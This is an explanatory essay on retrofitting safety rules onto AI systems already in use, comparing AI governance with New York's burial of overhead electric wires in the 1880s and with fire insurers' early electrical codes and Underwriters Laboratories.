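# Can safety requirements be retrofitted onto AI already in use across an economy?

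## What it means to apply a safety rule to technology already in use

Retrofitting means bringing something already in use up to a safety requirement made after it was installed. Owners fit old theatres with sprinklers, for example, and reinforce old buildings with steel against earthquakes. Artificial intelligence now poses the same problem, because businesses, public offices and households adopted it before most of its safety rules existed. Can governments, insurers and courts still bring it up to standard? Electricity spread in much the same way, and attempts to deal with old wiring go back to the 1880s.

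Suppose an electrician wired a house in 1950 with two-slot sockets, which have no earth connection but met the standards of the day. Some years later, the electrical code changes to require an earth wire at every socket, so that a fault in an appliance blows a fuse instead of leaving its metal case live. The old house is no more dangerous than it was before the change, but an inspector would now fail identical wiring in a new house next door. Somebody has to decide whether the old house must be rewired, by when, and who pays for opening the walls.

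All the houses with such sockets are part of an installed base, the units of a technology in use at a given time, whatever their age or version. A lawmaker who leaves them alone is grandfathering them, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule, either permanently or until someone changes it. The usual reason is lock-in, where users would lose more than they gain by replacing or changing what they have, even when something safer exists. An earth wire is cheap to install while the walls are open but expensive once they are plastered, and the family would have to pay now for protection against a shock that may never come.

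The completion rate is the share of affected units that a retrofit has corrected. It is easy to overstate. If 1,000 houses have the old sockets, the city has records of 600, and electricians rewire 540 of those, the city can report 90 percent when the true figure is 54 percent.

### Four ways to treat what already exists

Lawmakers can exempt technology already in use, apply the rule when an owner alters or sells it, set a deadline for all of it to comply, or order people to switch it off.

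In an invented example, a haulage company with 400 employees buys a hiring filter in 2024, a program that scores job applications and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. In 2027 the legislature requires an independent test of every such filter for bias against older applicants, and nobody has tested the company's filter.

An exemption lets the company keep its untested filter for as long as it likes, and applicants over fifty will continue to face it. A competitor that buys a filter in 2028 has to pay for a tested one. Exemptions are cheap to administer, but they give owners a reason to keep exempt systems running.

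Applying a safety rule only when something is altered or sold is often a sensible compromise for houses, since a rewiring or a sale tends to bring an expert into the building anyway, but it is slow. If one house in twenty changes hands each year, at random, about 36 percent have still not changed hands after twenty years. The filter's vendor, by contrast, may adjust the scoring every month. If each adjustment counts as an alteration, the exemption ends within weeks, and a vendor who wants to keep it will stop sending improvements, including security fixes. If only a "major" change counts, lawyers will argue about what "major" means. There may also never be a sale to trigger the rule, because the company pays for the filter by subscription.

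A deadline of January 2029 for every filter would end that argument, but someone would then have to find the filters. The invented country has no register of them, and the company may not think of its software as AI. If the vendor has gone out of business, there may be nobody who can correct the model.

An order to switch off the filter takes effect fastest and doesn't require a working fix, but the disruption is immediate. By 2027 the company has let two of its three recruiters go, so the one who remains would have to screen 900 applications a month without the filter. A regulator who knows this will hesitate to give the order. Lawmakers can also combine the four approaches, for instance by exempting filters until they are altered and setting a final date for any that remain exempt.

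### The Collingridge dilemma

It would have been simpler to write the rule before anybody bought a filter. David Collingridge explained why that seldom happens in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is still new enough to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Others named this the Collingridge dilemma. In 2024 nobody could show that the hiring filter marked down older applicants, because it had not been used yet. By 2027 there are three years of data, but the employer has two fewer recruiters, which makes the filter harder to give up.

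Collingridge argued that change becomes expensive once a technology is part of the whole economic and social fabric, in a passage that Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) reprints. Other equipment, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing one means changing the rest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on politics: groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. The difference matters when planning a retrofit, because a subsidy might persuade a family to replace old sockets but would do much less to win over an industry that earns its living from the technology.

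Collingridge did not mean his dilemma as a reason to give up. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* and point out that he never called it insurmountable. They argue from it for regulating early and adjusting the rules as evidence comes in. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's work, which is largely about ways out. Several of these concern the late stage: keeping more than one technical option alive, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, choosing technology that still performs tolerably when somebody has made a mistake, and managing entrenchment. The haulage company, for example, would have found the 2027 rule much less painful if it had kept a second recruiter.

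How hard it is to control a technology already in use depends partly on earlier choices. The difficulty varies from one technology to another, and it varies a great deal within AI.

### Who can change an AI system once it is in use

Changing a house's wiring takes a person in the house with tools. With AI, it is often less obvious who could make the change. The two parties that matter most are the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Here the vendor of the filter is the provider and the haulage company is the deployer. What each can do depends on where the software runs.

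A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers reach it over a network, so the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone. If the hiring filter is hosted, the vendor can correct its scoring overnight for every customer. But flaws spread just as widely. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn of monoculture, in which one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle fault in them turns up everywhere.

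Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, itself a provider, also describe a limit on what providers can achieve by changing only the model. Much of what an AI system can do comes from tools, elaborate prompts and supporting software (known as a scaffold) that people add after training, and developers cannot foresee all of these additions. The hiring model might be sound while the company's instruction to "prefer recent graduates" causes the harm, in which case correcting the model would not fix the problem.

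Software on a customer's own machines is closer to the old house. The provider can write a correction, but the customer has to install it, and may not want to if it has spent a year adapting the program to its payroll system. Customers end up on different versions, and the provider may not know who has which.

Applying a safety rule to AI built into devices, such as cars, warehouse robots and hospital scanners, can mean changing hardware as well as software. Some manufacturers can update software over a network, but others must send a technician, and a software update cannot add a missing sensor. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, worries chiefly that such machines will spread faster than public institutions can observe their effects and respond. Liu argues that this is harder because the firm supplying the model, platform or cloud service shapes what a robot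 can do, while the injuries and changes to people's jobs occur in the warehouse. An inspector there may find nobody on site who can alter the machine. Liu also shows that such machines are hard to count. Manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that statistic does not separate robots running general AI models from conventional ones, and Liu judges the former to be mostly at the research, pilot or early commercial stage.

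An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer can publish a safer version and take down the old one, but every copy already downloaded keeps working as before. If the haulage company built its filter on such a model, only the company can fix the filter or turn it off.

Goemans and colleagues consider open-weight models harder to make safe than proprietary ones, which they say also weakens control over hosted models. A small model can make up some of its disadvantage by using more computing power on each answer. In one case they cite, such a technique brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with OpenAI's larger o3-mini at its high setting. A user who loses access to a hosted model may therefore be able to switch to an open-weight one. They propose, in part, governing the cloud services on which people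 run powerful models. That could cover an open-weight model on rented computers, but probably not one on a user's own machine.

The technical half of Collingridge's late-stage problem, the difficulty of changing the technology itself, therefore nearly disappears for hosted models, while open-weight models are almost impossible to change once released. The organisational half remains in both cases, because organisations have arranged their work around the technology. A provider can withdraw a hosted filter for job applications in a minute, but the employer's one remaining recruiter would then have 900 applications to read.

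### How many businesses use AI

Nobody knows the size of AI's installed base, because official surveys count the businesses that use AI and not the systems they use.

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of American businesses with employees used AI, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, according to the latest results of the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey represents all employer businesses except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). A business is included if it used AI even once in the previous two weeks, so a firm that drafted a single advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that scores every loan with AI.

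The share of firms counted as using AI depends on how the question is worded. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces how the Bureau's wording changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and that September about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the share was about 30 percent. Some of the increase was real growth, but much of it must have come from the broader question. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI, and the overall share hardly moved. Legislators face the same choice of wording when they define AI, and a few words may double the number of firms that have something to retrofit.

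Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages to early October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Use also varies by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 39.7 percent for the information sector in early May and around 14 percent for retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. So a regulator with few inspectors could reach a large share of the affected workforce by starting with big employers.

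Firms' plans have so far predicted the growth of AI use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it at the end of June. Over 20 percent planned to use it in the first half of 2026, and adoption was 21.7 percent at the end of that June, according to Kent Applied's table.

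About 20 percent of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to the Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives 7.7 percent for 2021. Eurostat counts only enterprises with at least ten employees, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the American ones. They are also probably well out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) records a rise of 17 percentage points in one year, though Finland started far above the EU average.

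A Eurobarometer survey from October 2026 found a higher figure, 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) explains that the survey also covered "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers set tasks and schedules or judge performance, sometimes without any AI. Most of the users called their use limited and experimental. That may be the most encouraging detail for retrofitting in any of these surveys, because a firm can drop an experiment far more easily than a system it has reorganised around.

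None of these headline figures separates hosted models from downloaded ones, or current versions from old ones. If a government tomorrow set a deadline for all AI in use, it could not calculate what share had met it, because it would not know how many systems the deadline covered.

### The comparison with early electrical regulation

Two writers on AI governance compared the field with the early regulation of electricity in an essay they drafted in April 2022 after about two weeks of research. They looked mainly at the United States from the late 1800s to the early 1900s, and at Britain's nationalisation of its power industry. Their main conclusion was that public fear after deaths and fires brought regulation that might not have come otherwise, and they expected the first serious AI accidents to create a similar opportunity. They warned that interested parties would also use that opportunity,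 as Thomas Edison did when he cited deaths from electricity in arguing for a ban on the alternating current his competitors sold. They also found that early experts had a lasting influence on electrical codes, that insurers did much to spread those codes, and that regulation had to change as the industry matured.

The two wrote that neither had a background in history, and one of them thought it more likely than not that the essay contained an important error. Their conclusions are better treated as suggestions to check against the historical record.

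The essay points out that a house on the electricity supply has a meter, which shows how much it draws, and a fuse box, which limits the current. It found nothing comparable in place for reducing the risks of AI. The provider of a hosted model could at least measure and limit what each customer does with it, but not once a model has been downloaded. The essay also predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity did, partly because running a trained model costs so much less than training one. If that is right, there will be less time after the first clear evidence of a harm before the installed base is too large to change cheaply. Most of the essay, though, is about how rules for new electrical work developed, and it discusses existing wiring only in passing.

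## New York's overhead electric wires, 1884 to 1890

In 1880s New York, the problem was the wiring already in place. Telegraph companies had been stringing wires on poles since 1845, and wires for telephones, fire alarms and stock tickers followed. The deadliest wires belonged to the electric light companies. In December 1880 the Brush company set up arc lamps along Broadway, according to Geographic Guide's *Wired Cityscapes in New York City*. An arc lamp makes light by driving a high-voltage current across a gap between two carbon rods, and each one replaced an estimated four or five gas lamps, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. By 1886 more than 1,500 arc lamps lit the streets, according to Virtual New York, a history site at the City University of New York. Thomas Edison had been putting his company's wires underground since 1882, but his competitors used poles because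 they were much cheaper than trenches.

In June 1884 the state legislature ordered every telegraph, telephone and electric light wire in cities of at least 500,000 people underground by 1 November 1885. If the owners missed that date, the city government had to take down whatever still hung overhead. The owners had more than sixteen months, but the legislature had not provided any conduits (the channels under a street that carry cables) or appointed anybody to plan them. Enforcing the law as written would have cut off the city's telegraph, telephones and electric street lighting in one go. Nobody did. Compliance was "an impossibility", as the New York Supreme Court's *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* later put it in 1889. (Despite its name, that court is not the state's highest.)

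The legislature tried again in June 1885, less than five months before the deadline. It created a board of three residents with no stake in the business. Companies could propose their own conduits, but if the board found no suitable plan within 60 days, it had to devise one and could make every company use it. The board could also let wires stay overhead in thinly populated streets, or where burying them was impracticable. The policy was now to convert the overhead systems "as soon as possible, without impairing the efficiency of their service".

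Workmen laid the first conduits, which New Yorkers called "subways", in September 1886. In April 1887 the board contracted with a single firm, the Consolidated Telegraph and Electric Subway Company, to build more and charge the wire owners rent.

A third act, in June 1887, confirmed the contract, added the mayor to the board, renamed it the Board of Electrical Control, and changed the deadline. Once the board judged the conduits in a street ready, it would notify the owners of the wires there, who then had 90 days to move their wires into the conduits and take down their poles. If they failed to, the commissioner of public works would clear the street on the mayor's written order. This was much better than the 1884 rule, because the deadline did not start until there was somewhere to put the wires. The act also required the board's permission for any wire above ground, which caused trouble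 later.

### The deaths of 1889 and the order to cut

The blizzard of March 1888 brought down many of the poles, and people died after stepping on wires hidden by snow. In April 1889 a federal judge lifted a stay that had protected the poles of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and within days crews were cutting them down with axes.

The lighting wires were in worse condition, and people kept dying. After one death in 1889, a coroner called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life" and urged the authorities to bury them all. Mayor Hugh Grant asked the Board of Electrical Control to have its expert remove every badly insulated wire immediately. The board at first declined, but on 9 October it told all companies to stop using their overhead lighting wires until the expert had certified them as safe.

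Two days later an electric current killed a Western Union lineman above a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung burning in the wires. On 12 October Grant ordered the commissioner of public works, Thomas Gilroy, to take down all badly insulated electric light wires. By the evening of the 14th more than 1,000 electric lights were out (Jonnes, 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*).

The companies went to court. They complained that Gilroy's men had cut blocks of sound wire along with the bad, and that the wires had decayed only because the board refused permits to repair them. A judge granted an injunction that barred Gilroy from touching a wire unless he first listed its defects in writing and allowed a reasonable time for repair. The injunction made an exception where conduits were ready and the owner had notice to move. The board could still order defective wires out of use, but only until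 the owner had insulated or replaced them.

### Why the companies lost

Before the end of the year, three judges of the same court, sitting on appeal, reversed the order. Presiding Justice Van Brunt reduced the case to two questions. The first was whether the board's refusal of repair permits, if wrongful, excused the companies for leaving their wires dangerous. The second was whether the commissioner had to warn the owner of a deadly nuisance and wait before removing it.

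Van Brunt answered that the companies could have sought the permits through a mandamus, a court order compelling an official to perform a duty, but had not made "the slightest effort" to get one. He suspected that they had found the board's refusals convenient, since repairs cost money. The companies also damaged their case by stating in their own complaint that the board had settled the quarrel over repairs before the suit began. Other papers dated the settlement to August 1889, about two months before the order to cut. The remaining dispute was over replacing old wires with thicker ones that could carry more current. Van Brunt considered this new construction, which was therefore at the board's discretion.

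He was harsher on the question of notice. The companies had conceded that their wires could kill unless perfectly insulated, and the evidence showed that many were in a terrible state. He held that anybody may remove a public nuisance that threatens life, and that an official responsible for the streets has a duty to do so, because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure".

The companies had also argued that the decision would leave their large investment at the mercy of officials, and that they deserved at least a warning of each defect. Van Brunt replied that inspecting the wires was their own job, and that they were asking the city to do it for them. Justice Barrett, concurring, took the investment more seriously. He wrote that the companies had spent heavily in reliance on permission from the legislature and the city, and had acquired property rights that the state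 could not take without compensation. But that permission had never included a right to run deadly wires over a public street. The companies had organised under a statute of 1848, when nobody had imagined this kind of lighting.

The judges also limited the city's power. They assumed that a company could keep sound overhead wires until the conduits were ready, and could repair them subject to reasonable rules. They agreed with the lower court that the board had gone too far in keeping wires out of use until its expert approved them, since the expert might never do so. Gilroy could remove only what the danger required, and if an owner sued him, he would have to prove that the wires he had cut were a nuisance.

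The judges based his authority on the much older law of nuisance, not on the three acts about burying wires passed from 1884 to 1887. The acts' 90-day procedure applied only where conduits were ready, and for these companies they mostly were not. The dangerous wires finally came down under a rule that would have applied even without the acts.

### Dark streets

By the end of 1889, 90 percent of the electric street lamps under contract had gone out, leaving 134 of 1,316 lit, according to the *Report for the Quarter and Year ending December 31, 1889* in the City Record, the city's official journal. The next two sets of figures come from the journal's *Report for the Quarter ending March 31, 1890* and *Report for the Quarter ending September 30, 1890*.

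| Period | Wire removed (miles) | Poles removed | Electric street lights in use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 1889 | about 2,051 | 1,531 | about 1,300 |
| October to December 1889 | about 709 | 1,061 | 145 |
| January to March 1890 | 903 | 759 | 871 |
| July to September 1890 | 1,100 | 279 | 881 |

About three quarters of the wire removed in 1889 came down before the October crisis. But the mileage removed is a poor measure of safety. The department that did the work described most of its street clearance that year as the removal of "dead and defective" wires and poles, and taking down a dead telegraph wire is different from making a live lighting circuit safe. The department also did not report how much wire hung over the city to begin with, so nobody can calculate what share it removed. The number of lives the campaign saved is just as hard to estimate, because the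 mayors' papers contain few statistics on electrocutions.

New York could switch off nine tenths of its electric street lamps because it still had its old gas lamps. In the last quarter of 1889, workmen refitted 6,381 of them, reconnected them to the mains and relit them in place of 1,190 electric lamps. The gas companies were still operating, and their mains still ran under the streets. If the city had scrapped its gas lamps, it would have had to choose between dark streets and the overhead wires, and Grant might have found it much harder to give his order.

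The lighting companies bore much of the cost. In March 1889 city officials had approved a clause for the coming year's street-lighting contracts, printed in the City Record's *Minutes of the Proceedings of the Officers designated in Section 69*. Under the clause, a company had to move its wires underground if the board ordered it to, and the city owed nothing for light it did not receive in the meantime. Neither side could claim damages. At the contract prices, the 1,316 lamps together earned about $438 a night.

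In the first three months of 1890 alone, 746 electric street lamps came back into service, even though newspapers abroad thought electric lighting was finished. Papers Past's *Electric Lighting*, an Otago Daily Times article of February 1890, reprints a cable from New York saying that the Brush company had dismissed all its men, about 500, and that the lighting companies were "practically going out of business". A second cable in the same article described a more lasting problem with the underground conduits where the law required the wires to go. Gas from leaking mains was seeping into them, where sparks ignited it, and one explosion had thrown several tons of pavement into the air.

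### What caused the delay

The lack of conduits held up burial more than anything else. In October 1889, more than five years after the first act, the United States Illuminating and Brush companies still did not have enough conduit for their wires, and the board had not let them build any to their own plans. When builders finished more conduits that winter and the companies moved their wires in, well over half the lost street lamps were working again by the end of March. A deadline can only work if there is somewhere compliant to move to, and in 1884 the legislature had set the date first and left the conduits for later. (European lawmakers have since had to postpone deadlines in their AI law.)

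Lawsuits added to the delay, but they cannot account for most of it. Virtual New York describes businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, winning an injunction whenever the city moved to bury the wires. Those injunctions may explain why so many telegraph poles were still standing in early 1889, but they do much less to explain the delay with the lighting wires. The United States Illuminating Company lost one suit against the board in January 1889, and that autumn it still had too little conduit to move its wires into.

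Burying the wires and insulating them were separate retrofits, and only burial had to wait for conduits. The companies could have re-covered or replaced bad wire on the existing poles at any time, if the board allowed it and they were willing to pay. The board had a reason to be strict about permits, because every improvement to the overhead system made it easier to keep. But if the companies' account of the permit refusals is even partly true, a rule meant to hasten the end of overhead wires made them more dangerous in the meantime. The companies seem to have been in no hurry either, since two months passed between the August settlement and the October shutdown.

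Permits also delayed at least one company that wanted to bury its wires. In 1883 the aldermen overrode the mayor's veto and authorised the New York Electric Lines Company to lay telegraph wires beneath the streets. The company later had to sue for permission to dig, and the dispute did not end until 1892, with the U.S. Supreme Court case *People New York Electric Lines v. Squire*.

In January 1890 Grant was confident that every pole would be gone by the end of the next summer. Contractors built 18.26 miles of conduit in the summer quarter of 1890, but the number of electric street lights had barely risen since March and was still about a third below the number under contract in 1889. The last overhead wires in Manhattan came down in 1904, when workmen removed a line of telephone poles along West Street, Tenth and Eleventh Avenues and Broadway. This was about fourteen years later than Grant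 had expected, twenty years after the first act and nearly nineteen after its deadline.

### The power to change what already exists

The legal question took much less time. New York's highest court upheld the 1885 act during the dispute with the New York Electric Lines Company, and a federal court did the same in April 1889. Western Union had a stronger claim than the lighting companies because it had accepted the terms of an 1866 act of Congress that let telegraph companies run lines along post roads. Every street in New York counted as a post road because letter carriers used it. The company argued that a state could not order it off those roads.

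In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*, Judge Wallace of the Circuit Court, S.D. New York, disagreed. He accepted that burying the wires would cost the company a great deal, interrupt its business and perhaps inconvenience it permanently. But he treated the acts as an exercise of the police power, a state's general authority to protect health and safety, and asked only whether the burden was reasonable. He noted that courts had already let states make railway companies put up fences and cattle guards at nearly comparable expense. He also refused to consider Western Union's complaint that some of the new conduits were defective, because officials acting in good faith were entitled to decide that question.

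Wallace did protect Western Union's wires along the structures of an elevated railway, which was itself a post road, until a higher court could decide. Removing those wires altogether looked to him more like abolishing the company's federal privilege than regulating it, and they were not inconveniencing anybody.

In 1891, another telegraph company demanded payment for poles and wires that the city had removed. In *American Rapid Tel. Co. v. Hess*, the New York Court of Appeals rejected the company's claim that the state had made an unbreakable contract by letting it use the streets. The judges reasoned that even if the company held some kind of franchise, the state had not given up its power to keep the streets safe.

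In these cases the wires ran over public streets, and the lighting wires were plainly dangerous. It was less clear what a legislature could demand of an owner who had built lawfully on private land and kept the building in good order. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such an owner in *Queenside Hills Realty Co., Inc. v. Saxl* (1946). In 1940 the company had built a four-storey lodging house on the Bowery in New York that met every law then in force. Four years later, after a deadly fire in an old lodging house elsewhere in the city, the state required automatic sprinklers in existing lodging houses that were not of fireproof construction. The owner said that sprinklers would cost $7,500 for a building worth about $25,000, and that their benefit would be negligible because the building was largely fireproof and had an alarm and a watchman.

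The company lost. Justice Douglas wrote that "in no case does the owner of property acquire immunity" from later safety laws by having complied with earlier ones. It also didn't matter that this building might be safe, since a legislature may regulate a whole class of buildings even if some of them are harmless. The ruling went well beyond the lighting case, in which Van Brunt had relied heavily on the companies' negligence and left open how he would have ruled if the owner had been blameless.

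The sprinkler law also reversed the usual practice of grandfathering by covering existing lodging houses but not new ones, so an identical building put up in 1946 would not have needed sprinklers. The owner called this unequal treatment. Douglas answered that nobody had shown that any such new lodging house existed, and that a legislature may deal first with the danger that already exists.

American owners were therefore unlikely to win a permanent right to keep equipment as they had installed it, although they could still challenge a particular demand as unreasonable. The lodging house company knew what compliance would cost, but a lighting company in 1884 could not have calculated the rent for conduit space because the city had not yet built any conduits.

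## Fire insurers' wiring rules and Underwriters Laboratories, 1881 to 1923

While New York's politicians fought over the wires above the streets, fire insurers were writing rules for the wires inside buildings. An insurer couldn't order an owner to rewire a mill, but it could charge more or refuse coverage, and most owners took that seriously. By 1897 American insurers had helped write a national electrical code, and by 1923 Underwriters Laboratories, which they had backed, was issuing 50 million safety labels a month. It is much less clear that insurers changed the wiring already in buildings.

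### Fires in the New England mills

The factory mutuals of New England were among the first insurers to deal with electric light. They were owned by the mill owners they insured, who in effect paid for one another's fires. Edward Atkinson, who became president of one of them, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, in 1878, recalled in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) that the mills' first electric lights were arc lamps fed by bare wires, sometimes one directly above the other. "Very frequent fires" followed in the first year, though none was very costly. The mutuals' experts then drew up rules for installing the lights, and by 1900 the Boston Manufacturers Mutual had still not suffered a considerable loss that it could attribute to electricity.

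Writers on electrical safety often cite 23 early fires in 65 mills, but their accounts differ. A FormLink Systems company blog post quotes an 1881 document as listing 65 installations of electric lighting in New England mills, "followed by 23 fires in six months". The post takes this from an article Allen Coggeshall published in a trade magazine in December 1946. Electrical Contractor, another trade magazine, reports that the factory mutuals insured 65 mills, 23 of which had electrical fires. The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of 1881.

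These three accounts cannot all be right. One badly wired mill could catch fire several times, so 23 fires need not mean 23 mills. The figure of 65 is not believable as the number of mills the mutuals insured, since Atkinson's company alone once had at least 150 properties lit by kerosene lamps. Coggeshall's version is the most plausible, and it fits Atkinson's memory of many small fires in the first year. But it is a quotation printed 65 years after the event, and no earlier source has been found. There is good evidence that fires were frequent, but not for the exact count. If the count is correct, there was about one fire for every three installations within half a year, which would explain why the insurers acted so quickly.

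### The New York rules of 1881

In a May 1881 letter, Thomas Edison told the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's fire insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The Board adopted wiring rules anyway on 19 October.

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* lists only five requirements. Wires needed 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps required, so that they would not run hot. They also needed a double coat of approved insulation. Installers had to keep the wires for incandescent lamps at least 2.5 inches apart, and those for arc lamps 8 inches. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom, to stop bits of burning carbon from falling out. Where current came from outside, the building needed a switch at the point of entry to shut it off.

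The Board attached its means of enforcement to the fifth rule. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission, stating how many lamps of each kind they planned and an electrician's estimate of how much electricity these would need. They also had to send in at least three feet of the wire they would use, with the electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. The Board's surveyors would inspect the installation, so the wires had to be easy to see. An owner could ignore these requirements, but risked paying more for insurance or having none.

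The Board was soon inspecting wiring. In May 1883, Edison asked it for a copy of the form it used when it passed a lighting company's wiring (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*). By then his company had stopped expecting special treatment. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co complained that fires from arc lamps had prejudiced insurers against electric light, and predicted that New York's rules would become national.

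The rules do not mention existing wiring. There was very little of it, because the Brush company had lit Broadway less than a year earlier and indoor electric lighting was newer still. The insurers thus largely avoided the problem the state legislature faced with the overhead wires in 1884.

### Five codes and a conference

Other insurers wrote their own rules. The New England Insurance Exchange adopted a set in May 1889 that replaced all its previous ones. The Boston Fire Underwriters Union shared another set with Atkinson's company and the Electric Mutual Insurance Company. By 1896 the United States had five electrical codes, which Electrical Contractor describes as incompatible with one another.

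The disagreements were partly about how much safety was worth paying for. The codes of the factory mutuals and the electric light companies' association let a size 0000 copper wire, nearly half an inch thick, carry 175 amperes. The National Board of Fire Underwriters allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, an engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower limit, explained that it kept a wire within 18 degrees Fahrenheit of its surroundings. The National Board's table allowed a rise of about 25 degrees, and Britain had just settled on 30. Kennelly reckoned that a person could still grip the wire in summer with a rise of 36 degrees. S. Dana Greene of General Electric suggested allowing 54, and remarked that people did not want to spend more on copper than they had to.

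Kennelly and Greene were speaking at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which met in New York on 18 and 19 March 1896 to agree on a single code. The National Electric Light Association, which represented the companies that sold electric light, had called the conference. Insurers, electrical engineers, architects, fire engineers and street railway delegates attended, as did representatives of General Electric, Westinghouse and the main telegraph and telephone companies.

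William Brophy, a delegate for the lighting association, opened by recounting how the association had met fourteen insurance organisations, representing a hundred or more companies, at Cape May in New Jersey in August 1890. They set up a joint bureau, and insurers across the country adopted its code. Brophy complained that the bureau's president had never called it together again, and that the electrical companies had since been "excluded from any participation" in changing the rules. William McDevitt, who worked for Philadelphia's fire insurers, supported this account. He had once proposed inviting the lighting companies to a meeting of insurance inspectors, and some of those present had objected.

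The complaint seems fair, though the companies had helped write the original code and had lost their say only in amendments. William Merrill of the National Board suggested at the conference that the italics in the Board's printed code marked where insurers had altered the lighting association's text.

The conference gave the companies part of what they wanted. Manufacturers of electrical equipment could attend future meetings and speak, but could not vote on rules. Greene himself signed this proposal as a member of the committee that made it. A separate committee of seven would prepare the code, with three seats for insurers and one each for the lighting association, the electrical engineers, the street railways and the architects.

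The lighting companies also wanted the rules to change less often. Their association's president, C. H. Wilmerding, told the conference that the companies were often advised to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. Each tightening of a code reduced the value of material a company already owned, even if it had not yet been installed.

### The 1897 code

The National Board of Fire Underwriters published its *National Electrical Code* in 1897. Delegates from nine national associations had voted unanimously to recommend it, but each association still had to approve it. The delegates set the limit for the disputed 0000 wire at 210 amperes if it had rubber insulation. They said they chose this limit because heat slowly ruins rubber, not because the insulation might catch fire. Owners who had kept to 175 amperes could now load the wire more heavily, while those who had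 loaded it to the National Board's old limit now exceeded the new one by 8 amperes.

The code was not a law, and the "Inspection Department having jurisdiction" that applied it could waive or modify many requirements in writing. Most inspectors at the time came from the insurance industry, according to Electrical Contractor, so insurers played a large part in both writing the rules and deciding whether a building met them.

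Factory mutuals also used contract law. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* advised mill owners to put a clause in every contract for electrical work requiring the contractor to follow the code and use only fittings from the mutuals' approved list, which they revised every quarter. A contractor who signed was legally bound to follow the code, even in a town with no electrical ordinance.

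Some cities already enforced wiring rules by law. Pittsburgh did so by ordinance, and Morris Mead, who ran its Bureau of Electricity, told the 1896 conference that he would not put the rules "on a basis of 'Please, will you.'" Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over responsibility for the code in 1911, and all fifty states have since adopted it, according to the NFPA.

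### Merrill's laboratory

The code repeatedly required "approved" equipment, so somebody had to test it. Some years earlier, as a young electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers, Merrill had urged them to set up a testing service, but they refused. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, which Merrill later founded, describes how he got the chance to set one up.

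Chicago was preparing a world's fair for 1893, in halls of plaster and jute with miles of electric wire running through them. In 1892 the insurers considered refusing cover. The fair's director responded by strengthening the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections, while the insurers brought Merrill from Boston to examine the wiring and the exhibits. They agreed to insure the fair, partly because of his inspections. A few electrical fires still broke out. The threat to withhold cover worked while the builders were still on site, when changes were easiest to make.

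Manufacturers Merrill met at the fair asked him how they could show that their products were safe. In 1894, with backing from insurers and some of those manufacturers, he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a fire patrol station in Chicago. His first report, in March, was on an asbestos paper that its maker described as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof, but not that it was non-absorbent or would work as electrical insulation. In 1895 he and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. He later incorporated the bureau as Underwriters Laboratories.

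By the 1910s the laboratory had a routine for testing devices. A manufacturer applied with a description of the device, and the engineers replied with the number and sizes of samples they wanted. They tried to reproduce the conditions the device might meet in use, including ones harsh enough to break it. Their report set out the maker's claims, the tests, the device's record in service and their conclusions. A council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurers, reviewed the findings. In 1916 the process took a month on average. If the result was favourable, the laboratory sent it to the insurers who subscribed to its bulletins.

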